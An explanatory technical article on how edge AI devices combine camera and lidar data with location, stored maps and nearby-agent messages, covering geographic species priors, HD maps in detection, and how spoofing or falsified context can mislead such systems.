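# Location, maps and signals from nearby agents in edge AI: how they are used and how they are falsified

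## What contextual side information is, and why a device would trust it

An edge device is a phone, camera, drone, robot or vehicle that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model on its own hardware instead of sending its data to a remote computer. One reason to run the model locally is that networks fail. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind and low-vision people, notes that connections drop in basements and underground stations, where users are most exposed. In a trial the survey describes, people wearing smart glasses had to reach for an object. They took 53 seconds on average with a local model and 126 seconds with a cloud service, partly because the cloud model misjudged where things were.

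However, a local device's memory, computing power and energy decide whether it can run a model at all, as *Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains. A model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, needs 28 gigabytes at full numerical precision. Storing each number in four bits cuts that to 3.5 gigabytes, which is still a lot for a camera or a small drone. Compression shrinks models further, but it can reduce their accuracy.

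Contextual side information, or context for short, is any input to the model other than the main sensor data. Engineers often use the word more broadly. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles*, count weather, the driver's gaze and the car's own speed as context too. Three kinds matter most here, because each depends on information from outside the device:

- **Location.** A nature app on a phone can use the place where someone took a photograph to rank a local bird above a lookalike from another continent.
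- **Maps.** A car nears a junction while another car approaches from the side. Waymo (2020), the driverless-car company, gives this case: its stored map shows that the other driver has a stop sign, so the system can react early if that driver is going too fast to stop.
- **Signals from nearby agents.** An agent is any vehicle, robot or piece of roadside equipment that can send a message. A roadside transmitter can report an active school zone or a stopped school bus, and the car then alerts its driver.

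### Why context suits a small device

Context takes little computation to read. A location is a handful of numbers, and maps can be small too. Duvallet's *Kodiak AI sparse maps* describes a highway map for driverless trucks that holds lane boundaries, road connections and speed limits in a few kilobytes per mile. The company sends updates to its trucks almost every day. Somebody has already done most of the work elsewhere by surveying the road and checking the result, so the truck only has to look up the answer.

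Context can also reduce the computation a device needs to process its sensor data. Liu and colleagues report that EcoFusion, a system that chooses which sensors to combine according to the scene, used 60% less energy than a fixed combination and detected objects 9.5% better. Its cues describe the driving scene, so the figures do not apply to maps or radio messages.

More importantly, context can help identify objects that are ambiguous in a poor image. Oliva and Torralba's *The role of context in object recognition* shows a blurred street scene in which viewers see a car and a pedestrian. The two blobs are the same shape, with one rotated 90 degrees, so viewers rely on the surrounding street to tell them apart. Context helps most when an object is small, camouflaged or partly hidden, which is also when a small model with a modest camera does worst.

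Coarse context can still help. In the experiments of *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), people recognised objects better with surroundings in view, even heavily blurred ones. Blurring the object itself usually did more damage. Both studies concern scenery within a single picture, which is closely related to location and map data but not the same. Context that does not fit can make recognition less accurate. Oliva and Torralba describe an older experiment in which viewers identified a loaf of bread more accurately after seeing a kitchen counter, but were less accurate with an inappropriate pairing, such as a kitchen counter and a bass drum.

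### Context as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining context with what a sensor records. Its odds form is the easiest to follow. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% equals odds of 3 to 1. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of course notes from MIT, state the rule as follows:

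*posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds*

The prior odds apply before the new data arrive, and the posterior odds apply afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of those data if the hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if it is false. A factor above 1 supports the hypothesis, a factor below 1 counts against it, and a factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a delivery robot's camera picks up a blurred upright shape at the kerb, which is either a pedestrian or a mailbox, with even odds at first. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A pedestrian is three times as likely as a mailbox to produce such an image, so the camera alone gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, for a pedestrian. But the robot's map shows a mailbox at that spot, and such an entry is 20 times as likely if the shape is a mailbox than if it is a pedestrian. This changes the odds to 3 to 20, so the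 probability of a pedestrian falls from 75% to 13%.

Context affects the robot's conclusion most when the sensor evidence is weakest. If the image is sharp, with a Bayes factor of 500 in favor of a pedestrian, the same map entry still leaves odds of 25 to 1, or a 96% probability, that a pedestrian is there.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is why people speak of evidence adding up. For the blurred shape, the camera contributes about +1.1 and the map about −3.0, for a total of −1.9. The result is the same whether the designer treats the map as a prior or as a second piece of evidence.

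This calculation makes two assumptions. The first, which Orloff and Bloom state explicitly, is conditional independence, which means that once the truth is fixed, one source's report gives no further information about the other's. If a map entry and a message from a passing vehicle both come from the same faulty database, multiplying 20 by 20 gives a factor of 400 when the evidence supports only 20.

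The second assumption is that the Bayes factor still describes the source. If the mailbox entry appears in 80% of cases when a mailbox is there and in 4% when a pedestrian is, we get the ratio of 20. If there is also a 10% chance that somebody has planted the entry regardless of what is at the kerb, the two probabilities become 82% and 13.6%, and the ratio falls to about 6. A model trained only on unfalsified maps will keep using 20.

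Some designs limit the influence of context directly. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, built an image-recognition network that makes two predictions, one from the object alone and one from the object with its surroundings. It also estimates a confidence *p*, between 0 and 1, in the first prediction, and then blends the two:

*final prediction = p × (object alone) + (1 − p) × (object with context)*

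When *p* is 0.9, the prediction that uses context makes up only a tenth of the result, which protects the network from false context whenever the object is clearly visible. In fog or darkness, *p* should fall, and then little prevents false context from changing the result.

### Missing, mistaken and falsified context

Context can be missing, as when a car loses its satellite position in a tunnel or a phone loses its network in a basement. Disturbances in the upper atmosphere can also interrupt satellite signals, and a jammer can block them deliberately by transmitting noise over them. The device can usually detect the gap and fall back on its own sensors, which amounts to using a Bayes factor of 1 for the missing context.

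Mistaken context arrives normally but is unintentionally wrong. An outdated map is the standard example. Duvallet describes construction zones that appear overnight and make last week's detailed map inaccurate. These errors stay where the road changed, and every passing vehicle can observe them, so a fleet can find and fix them. Waymo's cars compare live sensor data with the stored map and share any differences with the rest of the fleet.

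Falsified context is contextual information that someone has deliberately made wrong. Spoofing means supplying a false signal or message that the receiver accepts as real. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses the term for counterfeit satellite signals that give a receiver the wrong position or time. The term also covers forged messages from vehicles.

Jamming and spoofing can be hard to tell apart in practice. According to Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a manual for aircraft equipment, a spoofer who only partially captures a receiver produces effects much like jamming. If the capture is complete and goes undetected, the equipment gives misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last. A lost position may therefore be the first sign of a failed spoofing attempt.

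Neither jamming nor spoofing is rare. On November 25, 2026, EASA listed 43 regions of airspace as affected by jamming or spoofing in the previous seven days, including Ankara, Delhi and Helsinki. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) reports that malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times the figure for the previous quarter. These figures cover aircraft and ships, so they don't show how often a phone or a car receives a false signal.

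### Where an attacker can stand

Falsifying context requires access to it, and the access determines both what an attacker can change and how many devices the change reaches.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker can change | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|
| Near the device, with a radio transmitter | The satellite signal or other broadcast that the receiver picks up | The false signal reaches only receivers in range |
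| Among the contributors to a shared map | A road, closure or speed limit that other users then download | Reviewers and other contributors can reverse the edit |
| Inside a messaging system, with valid credentials | The position, speed or objects that the attacker's own vehicle reports | The credentials give investigators something to trace or revoke |
| At the roadside | Signs, markings or objects that cameras see and mapping vehicles may record | The attacker must go there, and the alteration stays in view |

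A digital signature can prove that a message came from an enrolled vehicle and that nobody altered it on the way, but it cannot prove that the vehicle reported its true position.

An attacker at the roadside is a special case because a doctored sign deceives the main sensor first, so context can serve as a defence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a camera that detects a stop sign where the roadside data include no such intersection. This mismatch can trigger a closer check for a printed pattern designed to fool the camera. But an outdated record would cause the same mismatch, so the mismatch alone doesn't show which source is wrong. Comparing the two sources also fails against an attacker who can falsify both.

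### When context pays on average

Whether to use context at all looks at first like a matter of simple bookkeeping. Imagine a device that answers correctly 80% of the time from its sensor alone. True context raises that to 90%, and false context lowers it to 40%. If context is false in a fraction *f* of cases, the average accuracy is

*0.90 × (1 − f) + 0.40 × f = 0.90 − 0.50 × f*

This average stays above 0.80 as long as *f* is below 0.20. The device gains 10 points when the context is true and loses 40 when it is false, so it breaks even at a false rate of 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. It averages 89.5% at a false rate of 1% and 85% at a rate of 10%. Ordinary map errors and occasional bad signals would rarely push the rate close to 20%, so a designer who expected nothing worse would have good reason to include the context.

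That reasoning assumes that false context occurs at random. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliable software, which has to survive random faults, from secure software, which has to survive an adversary who makes things fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time".

Suppose that one in a thousand of the same device's decisions is critical, such as whether to brake for something in the road, and that an attacker falsifies the context only for those decisions. The false rate is 0.1%, far below break-even, and average accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.95%. That drop wouldn't show up in a routine performance report. Yet the device is now wrong in 60% of the critical decisions, compared with 20% if it had never used context.

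An attacker can also wait for the sensor to struggle. Suppose half of the device's images are clear and half are poor, with these accuracies:

| | Sensor alone | True context | False context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 95% | 96% | 75% |
| Poor images | 65% | 84% | 5% |
| Average | 80% | 90% | 40% |

The averages are the same as before. If the attacker sends false inputs only when the image is poor, each one lowers the chance of a correct decision by 79 percentage points instead of 50, and the break-even rate drops from 20% of all decisions to just under 13%. An attack on 2% of decisions would still leave average accuracy above 88%, but the device would get 19 out of 20 of the attacked decisions wrong.

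*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can choose to strike only when the chance of success exceeds some threshold. The chance that an attack succeeds then depends on the attacker's patience, which the defender cannot infer from past averages. Average scores have a similar limitation in tests of AI models. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a score of 90% accuracy under attack gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

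The false rate *f* can also change over time. Hardly anyone has a reason to fake a location that no model uses, but people have more reason to do so once many devices depend on it. A rate from before the system's launch may therefore be badly out of date a year later.

Rejecting all context would be the safest response to false context, but it would lose the 10 points of accuracy that true context adds. A designer can instead limit how far context may move the answer. Suppose a cap lowers accuracy with true context from 90% to 87% but raises accuracy with false context from 40% to 75%. The device now gains 7 points when the context is true and loses 5 when it is false, so the break-even rate rises to 58%. Giving up three points of accuracy with true context is a real drawback, which may not be justified on a device that only names birds but probably is on a vehicle.

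## Location as evidence about what a camera sees

Plants and animals are a good test of location as context, because many species look alike but live in different places. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, give the example of the European toad and the spiny toad. A photograph may not show enough detail to tell them apart, but they live in different parts of Europe, so knowing where it was taken is often enough to identify the species.

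A geographic prior puts this knowledge into numbers. For each label a classifier can give, it gives the label's probability at a certain place, and sometimes time of year, before anyone looks at the picture.

### From coordinates to probabilities

A simple prior could store every past sighting and look up the nearest ones, but tens of millions of records would not fit on a phone. Mac Aodha and colleagues instead trained a small neural network, which works in four steps:

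1. The program scales the longitude, latitude and day of the year to numbers between −1 and 1, and replaces each number *x* with the pair sin(π*x*) and cos(π*x*). The three inputs become six. This wrapping places December 31 next to January 1, and the far east of the map next to the far west.
2. The network converts the six numbers into a list of 256 numbers that describes the place and date.
3. Each species has its own list of 256 numbers, fixed during training. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high total means that the species suits the place.
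4. A sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns each total into a probability that the species is present. The values need not add up to 1, since a single wood can hold a hundred kinds of bird.

The training data came largely from iNaturalist, a website and app where volunteers upload wildlife photographs and identify them together. These records show where people found a species but almost never where they looked without finding it. Mac Aodha and colleagues therefore treat a species as absent wherever nobody has recorded it. They call this a very strong assumption, but accept it because it lets the prior greatly reduce the probability of wrong answers.

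The assumption is least reliable where few people take photographs. *Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2023) notes that the 2018 iNaturalist dataset, a common benchmark for these methods, is heavily skewed towards the United States and Europe. In a region with few contributors, the prior can rate an animal as unlikely to be present only because few people were there to photograph it.

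### Multiplying the prior and the image

The image classifier and the prior each give a probability for every species *y*. The rule for combining them is

*P(y | image, place) ∝ P(y | image) × P(y | place) / P(y)*

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program calculates the right-hand side for each species, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1. *P(y)* is how common the species is in the data overall.

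The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which makes the left-hand side proportional to *P(image, place | y) × P(y)*. If image and place are independent given the species, the first factor equals *P(image | y) × P(place | y)*. Applying Bayes' rule again to each of these gives *P(y | image) / P(y)* and *P(y | place) / P(y)*, leaving out constants that are the same for every species. The original *P(y)* cancels one of the two denominators, and the other remains so that a species' overall frequency isn't counted twice.

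Mac Aodha and colleagues assume that all species are equally common, so *P(y)* drops out and only the multiplication remains. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) describes the same method of multiplying the two outputs and choosing the species with the largest product.

Suppose a photograph shows species B, but the classifier gives its lookalike, species A, a slightly higher score. Both species are equally common overall. The numbers in this example are invented.

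| | Image | Place | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True coordinates: A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 6% |
| True coordinates: B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 94% |
| False coordinates: A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 97% |
| False coordinates: B | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 3% |

With the true coordinates, the prior corrects the classifier's mistake. If false coordinates swap the two place values, the classifier's mild preference for the wrong species becomes 97% confidence. Someone who sees only that final figure can't tell that the picture itself was ambiguous.

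The place values differ by a factor of 25, so under the false coordinates B comes out ahead only if its image probability is above 96%, which is odds of more than 25 to 1. A designer can lower this threshold by adding a constant to every place value. Adding 0.1 changes 0.02 and 0.5 to 0.12 and 0.6, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the image gives B 90%, its final probability under the false coordinates is then 64% instead of 26%. The constant also weakens the correction when the coordinates are true, lowering B from 94% to 77% in the original example.

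Mac Aodha and colleagues found that a similar adjustment helped even when no one had falsified the location. Adding an equal amount for every species improved the simpler priors that look up nearby sightings, because some test photographs came from places with no sightings nearby.

The independence assumption is only roughly true. A photograph of a lizard may also show the desert behind it, and a classifier trained on such pictures can learn the link between desert and species. Multiplying by a geographic prior then counts the desert twice, once through the background and once through the coordinates. In *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition*, Chu, Potetz and colleagues (2019) point out this risk and test designs that avoid it.

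### How much location helped

On the 2018 iNaturalist benchmark, which has 8,142 species, a prior based on where and when each photo was taken raised a classifier's top-1 accuracy from 60.2% to 72.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from location, since accuracy still reached 72.4% without the date. The prior also helped a stronger classifier that used larger images, raising its accuracy from 66.2% to 77.5%.

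Mac Aodha and colleagues also tried the method on 100 everyday categories, including "band", "ford" and "ipod", but accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 50.7%. iPods look the same everywhere and are found everywhere, so knowing where a photo was taken does little to help identify one.

A designer can also give the coordinates to the classifier itself. Chu and colleagues, working at Google, compared four ways to use location on 5,089 iNaturalist species:

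- A count-based prior tallies the training records within a fixed distance of the photograph and multiplies the resulting shares with the classifier's output.
- A label list uses the same records but only to rule species out. Any species without a record within that distance disappears from the answer.
- In the late-addition design, a small network reads the coordinates and adds its output to the finished scores of the image classifier.
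- In the joint design, a network adds location information to the middle and upper layers of the classifier, and the two train together.

They tested these on Inception V3, a large model for servers, and most of them on MobileNetV2, a small model for phones.

| Use of location | Inception V3 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 59.6% |
| Count-based prior, best distance | 69.4% | not reported |
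| Label list, best distance | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Late addition | 79.0% | 70.7% |
| Joint training | 78.2% | 72.2% |

Late addition avoids the double counting because its location network trains on the image classifier's remaining errors, so it adds only evidence that the classifier has not already extracted from the background. Adding scores also follows the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule. If the independence assumption holds, the location network's ideal output is the logarithm of the Bayes factor for the place.

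On the phone model, joint training did best. Chu and colleagues explain that a classifier trained on images alone uses capacity on distinctions that location would settle, such as American against European magpies, and that a small model, unlike a large one, has no capacity to spare. The phone model with coordinates scored 72.2%, beating the server model without them at 70.1%. Location also helped most where training images were scarce. On the large model, late addition gained 11 points for species with fewer than 100 training images and 4.5 points for the rest.

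Joint training has drawbacks that the accuracy figures do not reflect. It needs a location for every picture, as Mac Aodha and colleagues note of an earlier joint design, whereas a device with a separate prior can leave the prior out when the location is missing. A jointly trained network also gives only one answer. With a separate prior, the device can compare its answers with and without location, and a large gap between them is a reason for a closer look.

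### Priors that made the answer worse

In Chu and colleagues' comparison, accuracy was 70.1% without location. The count-based prior lowered it at every distance they tried, to 69.4% at 100 miles and 66.5% at 1,000 miles. They attribute this to a mismatch between the training and test sets, because the test photographs were spread more evenly over the species. The label list supports that explanation, because it used the same records and ruled out the same species, yet it helped. The harm must therefore have come from the relative weights of the remaining species, which partly reflect how often people photograph each one.

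Four years later, Cole, Van Horn and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping*, trained networks to map species' ranges from 35.5 million iNaturalist records of 47,375 species, then used the maps as priors for classifying 282,974 photographs. The best network added 6.8 percentage points to the classifier's accuracy, while a simple grid of past sightings added 4.1. Priors from logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points. The logistic regression maps also matched expert maps of bird ranges poorly.

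However, a more accurate range map is not always a better prior. Cole and colleagues trained one type of network on at most 100 records per species, and then on all the records. The score for agreement with the expert bird maps rose from 73 to 78 out of 100, but the gain in photo identification fell from 6.6 to 5.0 points. The researchers suspect that the gain fell because the full set of records is heavily skewed towards common species. Zhu, Lange and Hamilton (2025), in *Investigating Different Geo Priors for Image Classification*, likewise conclude that an effective prior may need different qualities from an accurate range map. A designer therefore has to test the prior together with the classifier that will use it.

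All of these losses occurred with genuine coordinates. The break-even calculation for context depends on the true rate of false context, which includes errors in the prior as well as errors in the position.

### What apps and camera traps use now

iNaturalist adopted a prior of this kind in 2023 under the name Geomodel. In its announcement, iNaturalist reported that its vision model put the right species first in 75% of cases from the image alone, in 83% with a grid of past sightings, and in 87% with the Geomodel. The Geomodel has less than 2% as many numbers to store as the grid, which makes it small enough to run on a phone without a connection. It was still in service in January 2026, when iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026) announced a version covering 112,613 species and other groups.

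The service uses the prior in two ways. It multiplies the image scores by the Geomodel's values and, by default, hides every species that the Geomodel does not predict nearby. In iNaturalist's tests, this filter kept the correct species on the list in 94 of 100 cases. In the other six, the user would have to turn off the filter to see the correct species, even though the location was true.

According to iNaturalist's *Better use of location in Computer Vision suggestions*, an earlier version of the suggestions raised the rank of species seen nearby but did not lower the rank of others. Lowering them gave better answers on average in tests, but the team long held back because it also wanted the app to work in a garden full of ornamental plants or in a remote place with few records.

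Individual maps can still be very inaccurate. According to the announcement, the Geomodel predicted that the Mexican treehopper would be found in Cuba and the Galápagos, where it probably does not live. In a 2025 forum thread, *Force computer vision to back off on the specificity of suggested IDs*, a user complained that the predicted range of a wasp with confirmed records only in North America covered a vast area, including large stretches of ocean.

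Camera traps, unattended cameras that photograph passing animals, often use location more coarsely. SpeciesNet, a widely available classifier with more than 2,000 labels, filters its predictions by country. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026) compared SpeciesNet with DeepFaune-SSA, a model for 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animal, on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The regional model named the species correctly in 90% of images and SpeciesNet in 53%.

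Two details weaken the gap as evidence for short regional lists. SpeciesNet often gave a broader label when its confidence was low, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo, and Fergus counted these labels as wrong because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. When SpeciesNet named a species, it was right 94% of the time. Two other regional models, trained on the same data as DeepFaune-SSA, reached only 56% and 55%, mostly because they missed the animal in about a quarter of the images. The design of the model therefore mattered at least as much as the length of the list.

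### Using location to choose a smaller model

A short list of species can still save a lot of memory. *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring* (Azuh Mensah, Mand and colleagues, 2025) describes a MobileNet classifier whose last layer connects 1,280 internal values to 5,089 species. That layer uses 6.5 million of the model's 8.7 million parameters, but would need only 12,800 for ten species.

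The rest of the model can shrink too, because it has fewer things to distinguish. In *Towards Automatic Model Specialization for Edge Video Analytics*, Rivas, Guim and colleagues (2021) rely on the fact that a fixed camera always faces the same scene. A traffic camera at a city junction will hardly ever film wild animals, so a small network that handles only local objects can replace a large general one. Every camera then needs its own training, which their system automates by having a large model label pictures from the camera and training the small model on them.

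Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026), in *Scout*, extend the idea to wildlife cameras that start with no list of species at all. The user supplies the name of the location and some pictures of the empty site. The system then proceeds as follows:

1. A large model in the cloud, OpenAI's GPT-5, proposes species that are likely to live there.
2. The system downloads photographs of those species from iNaturalist, cuts out the animals and pastes them onto the empty pictures. This produces labelled training images with the right background and viewpoint.
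3. A planning program, also based on GPT-5, proposes sets of species, image sizes and degrees of compression. The system trains and tests each candidate before choosing one for the camera.
4. In the field, the small model names the animals on its list. A second output estimates whether an animal is off the list, and if that estimate reaches 0.5 the camera sends the picture to the cloud.
5. If the cloud model names a species that is new to the system, the system gathers pictures of it, retrains the small model and sends the update to the camera.

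The researchers replayed recorded images from 30 camera sites, ten each in the Serengeti, Nkhotakota in Malawi, and New Hampshire. In the main comparison, every edge method started with the region's ten most frequent species. In a second test, Scout had only the location and the empty pictures.

| Accuracy | Serengeti | Nkhotakota | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image sent to GPT-5 | 87.4% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
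| Best method with a fixed species list | 70.4% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Scout, starting with ten given species | 76.6% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| Scout, starting with the location only | 75.9% | 79.0% | 81.5% |

When Scout was given a list of ten species to start from, it used 62%, 59% and 71% less energy on the camera than sending every image to the cloud. Starting from the location alone was nearly as good, with a loss of at most 2.5 points.

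Rastikerdar and colleagues measured the energy used to run the model on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, but they estimated the energy used for radio transmission and left out the energy used in the cloud. The advantage depends on a poor connection. When they assumed five times the bandwidth at the Serengeti sites, sending everything to GPT-5 became the slightly better option.

Azuh Mensah and colleagues tried to avoid separate training for each site. They split parts of a small image model into many "experts", tiny subnetworks, only some of which process any given piece of an image. An additional training objective brought the model's internal description of each picture closer to a description of the place where it was taken, so that different experts would specialise in the animals of different regions. A user in one region could then download the model without the experts rarely used for local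 species. The finished model classifies pictures without coordinates, so location matters only in training and in choosing which experts to download.

On iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap images, the expert model needed only 9% fewer operations and 13% fewer parameters than the ordinary model. Across six regions, its accuracy ranged from 2.9 points below the ordinary model's to 0.4 points above it. On the larger iNaturalist data, a similar cut in operations lowered accuracy by 2 to 17 points. Removing more experts for a particular region saves more memory, but each removal generally lowers accuracy.

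The same experiments show that a narrow model needs enough local data. In the iWildCam region with only 598 training images, the ordinary model reached 82% after training on all six regions, but 39% after training on that region alone. Scout avoids this problem by making its own training images.

### Choosing by scene instead

A device can also select a model by what the camera currently shows. In *Anole*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 19 small vehicle detectors, each for a different kind of driving scene. For every frame, another network picks the detector most likely to do well. The researchers first defined the scenes by labels such as "urban", "night" and "rain", but detectors trained on those groups performed poorly even on their own scenes, so they also grouped the images by visual similarity.

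The evaluation used F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that penalises both missed vehicles and false alarms. On familiar but rapidly changing scenes, Anole scored 56.4%, compared with 50.7% for one large detector and 45.9% for one small one. On unfamiliar scenes the scores, in the same order, were 48.7%, 46.6% and 41.1%. Anole drew 45% less power than the large detector. The device doesn't have to hold all 19 detectors in fast memory. Room for five was enough, because a few of them are used most of the time.

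False coordinates cannot affect selection by scene, because it does not use them. It also responds to changes that coordinates miss, such as nightfall or the entrance to a tunnel. But the selector has no information beyond what the detector's camera provides, so a dirty lens or thick fog can mislead both at once. Scene analysis also cannot distinguish two toads that look alike and live in similar ponds 1,000 kilometres apart.

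### When the location is wrong

A wrong location can do more damage when it determines a label list than when it sets a prior. In the two-species example, false coordinates gave the true species a place value of 0.02, which a very clear picture could still overcome. Leaving the true species off a list is equivalent to giving it a place value of zero, which no image score can overcome, so the device has to give a wrong name or no name.

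*Scout* measured this effect directly, although it was studying new species rather than wrong locations. All six methods with a fixed list scored 0% on species outside it. This lowered overall accuracy only slightly because the lists fitted their regions. At the Serengeti sites, one of these methods was right for 75.1% of the animals on its list and 70.1% of all animals, which implies that only about 7% of the images showed an unlisted species. If a list for the wrong region omitted 80% of the animals that pass the camera, the same method would be right about 15% of the time.

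Scout's check for unlisted animals offers some protection against a false location, since it can send a picture of a strange animal to the cloud, but in New Hampshire it often missed rare species. The cloud model receives the location along with the picture, so a false location could influence the correction as well as the original list. If the camera has no connection, it keeps its current model.

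The effect of a wrong list can also last longer. A phone that multiplies by a prior recovers with the next photograph taken under true coordinates, but a camera that has downloaded the wrong model keeps making mistakes until something triggers a replacement. However, there are fewer ways to falsify a fixed camera's location. Scout's user types in the location once, and SpeciesNet needs only a country, so a false satellite signal would not necessarily affect either of them. The location they use depends more on whoever sets up the camera or can change its settings.

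Small errors in a phone's position should rarely matter. Chu and colleagues' label list worked best with a distance of 100 miles, and the ranges of most species do not change from one street to the next. To change an answer, an attacker would usually have to shift the position across the edge of a species' range. On a large country-based system, that could mean shifting it across a border.

A prior can also help find false data. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* describes ranking records by how poorly the species fits the place. In an earlier trial, a dragonfly expert checked the 223 most unusual of 2.1 million dragonfly records and found that 197 were misidentified. Some of the other 26 were genuinely unusual, such as a species that had spread into Colorado. Others, such as a dragonfly from Haiti, were unusual according to the model but did not surprise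 the expert. A false location attached to a correctly identified animal should stand out in the same way, but only if the identification did not rely on that location. If the prior has replaced species B with species A to suit the false coordinates, the record looks ordinary.

False records can also distort the prior built from them. The older iNaturalist grid showed the Mexican treehopper in southern Brazil, which iNaturalist attributed to a single observation that was probably misidentified. Someone could submit such records on purpose, although other users can correct them and a few may have little effect on a model trained on millions of observations.

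None of the studies cited here tested deliberately falsified locations, either during identification or in the training records. Mac Aodha and colleagues mention that coordinates can be inaccurate or intentionally obscured, but they did not measure the effect. Rastikerdar and colleagues always gave Scout the true location. A basic test would need only existing photographs with their coordinates swapped. Random swaps would show the effect of ordinary errors. To measure an attack, the tester would have to give each photograph the location that most favours the subject's closest lookalike, and report results separately for the photographs that are hardest for the classifier.

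A wrong answer matters little to someone naming a bird on a walk, but some camera traps already act on their results. Fergus describes three cameras in Kenya whose elephant alerts open a valve on the water supply to a well shared with the local community, so a missed or false detection there has a physical consequence.

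## How stored maps enter detection, mapping and route decisions

An ordinary navigation app uses a standard-definition (SD) map, which holds the road network but not the lanes. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Navigation Refinement*, describe such a map as a graph in which each road is a chain of short straight segments, and links show where a driver can get from one road to another. An app can use this map to plan a route across a city, but not to tell a driver which lane to be in.

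A high-definition (HD) map adds lanes, road edges, crossings, signs and signals, accurate to centimetres or decimetres. Some HD maps also record ground height. Waymo's map includes local rules that a car could not infer from camera images of the street. In parts of San Francisco, for example, a car may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 mph, and Waymo marks these zones on its map. Its mapping team also looks at which dropped kerbs lead to real driveways, because many shops have roller shutters that resemble garage doors.

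To make such a map, Waymo's staff first drive sensor-equipped cars down every street. Lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, records the surroundings in three dimensions. The company turns the recordings into a map and tests it before sharing it with the fleet.

### Cutting out the map around the vehicle

The map of a whole city is far too large to feed into a neural network, so a vehicle uses only the part around it. To find that part, it needs its pose, which means its position and heading. Suppose the vehicle is at (*X₀*, *Y₀*) and its heading makes an angle *θ* with the map's *X* axis. From the vehicle's point of view, a map point at (*X*, *Y*) then lies at

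*distance ahead = (X − X₀) cos θ + (Y − Y₀) sin θ*

*distance to the left = −(X − X₀) sin θ + (Y − Y₀) cos θ*

The program drops the points that are too far away and gives the rest to the model in one of two forms. A raster map is an overhead image with each pixel marked as road, pavement and so on. The vehicle stays at the same place in this image, so the map shifts and rotates as the vehicle drives. A vector map stores lines as lists of points, which preserves their direction and the detail that would be lost in pixels.

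Any error in the car's pose carries over to where it places map elements. A wrong position shifts every element by the same amount, whereas the effect of a wrong heading grows with distance. A heading error of one degree shifts a point 70 metres ahead by 1.2 metres to the side, about a third of a lane's width. Satellite positions are often not accurate enough, so Waymo locates the car by matching live sensor data with the map, which means the pose used to place the map elements depends partly on the map itself.

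### Finding vehicles and pedestrians

*HDNET* (Yang, Liang and Urtasun, 2020), first presented in 2018, describes an early object detector that uses HD maps. At the time, planning software commonly used these maps, but detection software mostly did not.

HDNET divides the space around the car into 20-centimetre cells and records which cells contain a lidar point. The map changes this input in two ways:

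- **Ground height.** The program looks up the height of the ground under each lidar point and subtracts it, which leaves the point's height above the road. If the road climbs by just one degree, a car 70 metres ahead stands 1.2 metres higher than the detector's own car. Without the subtraction, the detector would have to recognise cars at many different heights.
- **Road area.** The input gets an extra layer that contains 1 where there is road and 0 elsewhere. During training, the program sometimes leaves this layer empty so that the detector also learns to work without it.

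Where no HD map exists, two more networks, trained on existing HD maps, predict the ground height and the road area from a single lidar sweep.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on a dataset of more than a million lidar frames. They measured average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more vehicles with fewer false alarms.

| | 0–70 m | 30–50 m | 50–70 m | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
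| No map | 81.8% | 78.3% | 61.0% | 17 ms |
| Gain from a predicted map | +1.3 points | +2.3 points | +1.9 points | 47 ms |
| Gain from a stored HD map | +2.4 points | +3.4 points | +5.5 points | 17 ms |

The stored map helped most at long range, where few laser pulses return. It added 6.4 points between 60 and 70 metres but almost nothing within 10 metres. The gain from a predicted map peaked at 2.5 points between 30 and 40 metres and shrank beyond that, because the prediction relies on the same sparse lidar points as the detector.

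Using the stored map added no measurable time, while predicting one nearly tripled the time per frame, a difference that matters even more on an edge device. A predicted map can still be worth the extra time. KITTI, a public benchmark for car detection, has no HD maps, so Yang and colleagues used map-predicting networks trained on data from another continent. Average precision rose from 83.7% to 86.6% for cars rated moderately hard to detect, but fell slightly for easy ones, from 89.4% to 89.1%.

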